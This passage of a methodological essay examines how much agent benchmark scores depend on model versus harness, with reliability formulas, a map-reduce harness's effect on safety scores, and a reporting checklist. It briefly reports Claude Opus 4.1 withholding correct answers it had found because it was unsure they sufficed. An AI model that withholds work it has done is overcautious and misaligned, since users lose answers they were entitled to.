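In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in a common harness on only two of the benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used only one or two harnesses per benchmark and did not run every model on every benchmark. For example, they did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

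Several problems would remain even with more runs. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI models did better in the other. Some providers replaced a model's weights without changing its name. AssistantBench, another web benchmark, instructs agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but withheld its answer because it was unsure the information was sufficient.

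Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how much more tasks would help. They used a later version of the leaderboard's data, with 29,923 runs, 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. Their measure of *reliability* is the squared correlation between the scores a test gives and the scores that unlimited testing of the same kind would give. It runs from 0 to 1. In the notation used here, the reliability of a ranking of models is

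$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_H}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MH}^2$ are the variances of the model-task and model-harness interactions, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. $n_T$ and $n_H$ are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. There is no term for a harness effect that helps every model equally, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

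As $n_T$ grows, every term divided by it shrinks toward zero, but $\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H$ does not change. If $\sigma_{MH}^2$ equals $\sigma_M^2$, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one harness or 0.8 with four.

On the nine benchmarks, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. Reliability was lowest on Online Mind2Web, where unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.153. The low value fits the finding that Claude and OpenAI models did better in different harnesses on that benchmark. For ranking complete agents, reliability on the same data was between 0.935 and 0.994, because differences between harnesses are then part of what the ranking should measure. The leaderboard is therefore a good guide for choosing among the agents it lists, but a much poorer one for finding out which model is best.

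The estimates for models are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Few agents attempted the same task twice, so the analysis can't separate run-to-run noise from effects specific to a particular combination of model, harness and task.

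A ranking of models on agent work in general is more reliable when the same number of tasks is spread over more benchmarks, because a model's special advantage on any one benchmark then counts for less. Hardy and colleagues project that using all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Their adjusted ranking also agreed with four benchmarks outside the data better than a simple average did. But those comparisons covered only 6 to 20 models each, and the intervals for the two methods overlapped every time.

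### What a share of variance can hide

In Gringras's data, the choice between direct answers and the three harnesses explains 0.5% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This small share does not by itself show that harnesses hardly matter for safety scores.

But one harness, *map-reduce*, lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% for direct answers to 68.6%. It has the model divide a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers. The other two harnesses averaged 75.1% and 75.0%. The variance of these four averages is about 0.0009. Individual answers are scored safe or unsafe, and with about 74% safe overall, their variance is 0.19. Differences between the four conditions therefore account for about 0.4% of the variance, close to the published figure. This share is small mainly because its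 denominator includes all the variation between individual answers.

Averaging over models and benchmarks hides even larger effects. Map-reduce lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 37.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On a test of whether models echo the user's opinion, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average over five models on that test rose by only 0.4. With about 500 questions per cell, the 35.6-point gap between the two effects is roughly nine standard errors, even without pairing results by question.

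Part of the loss comes from the test format. When map-reduce divided a multiple-choice question, the parts usually lacked the answer options. In a follow-up on two of the benchmarks, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. A harness can therefore change a safety score substantially without an equal change in how safely the model behaves.

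Shares of variation also depend on whether they describe single runs or averages. Suppose models' success rates differ with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, a variance of 0.0064. That is under 3% of the variance of a single pass-or-fail run at 50% success. If every model attempts the same 100 tasks, differences in task difficulty cancel and chance adds at most 0.0025 to the variance of the models' average scores, so differences between models account for at least 72% of the variation in those averages. The shares in *MedicalHarness* describe averages, while the much smaller ones in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describe single runs.

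Finally, every share depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose, as in the experiment with three similar models on SWE-bench Verified. When Wang and colleagues compared all five of their models on questions about patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance in scores as changing the model. With only the three models in their main results, it produced 1.45 times as much.

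*How good is your harness?* presents a statistical method for dividing agents' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between model and harness. It concludes that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. These results, too, apply to the models and harnesses in its data.

### A reporting checklist

A report that compares policies or models should state:

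1. whether its claim is about named models, tiers of models or complete agents, and whether it concerns their ranking or the size of their scores;
2. the number of tasks, runs per task, harnesses and models in each tier, with a list of the combinations that nobody ran;
3. the version of each model, its settings, and the dates of the runs;
4. each model's result with and without the policy, before any averaging;
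5. how many tasks changed from failure to success and how many changed the other way;
6. the smallest average effect and the smallest interaction that the design had an 80% chance of detecting;
7. whether the error bars cover the choice of tasks, the choice of models or only repeated runs;
8. next to any share of variance, the models and harnesses behind it and the largest effect in a single cell.
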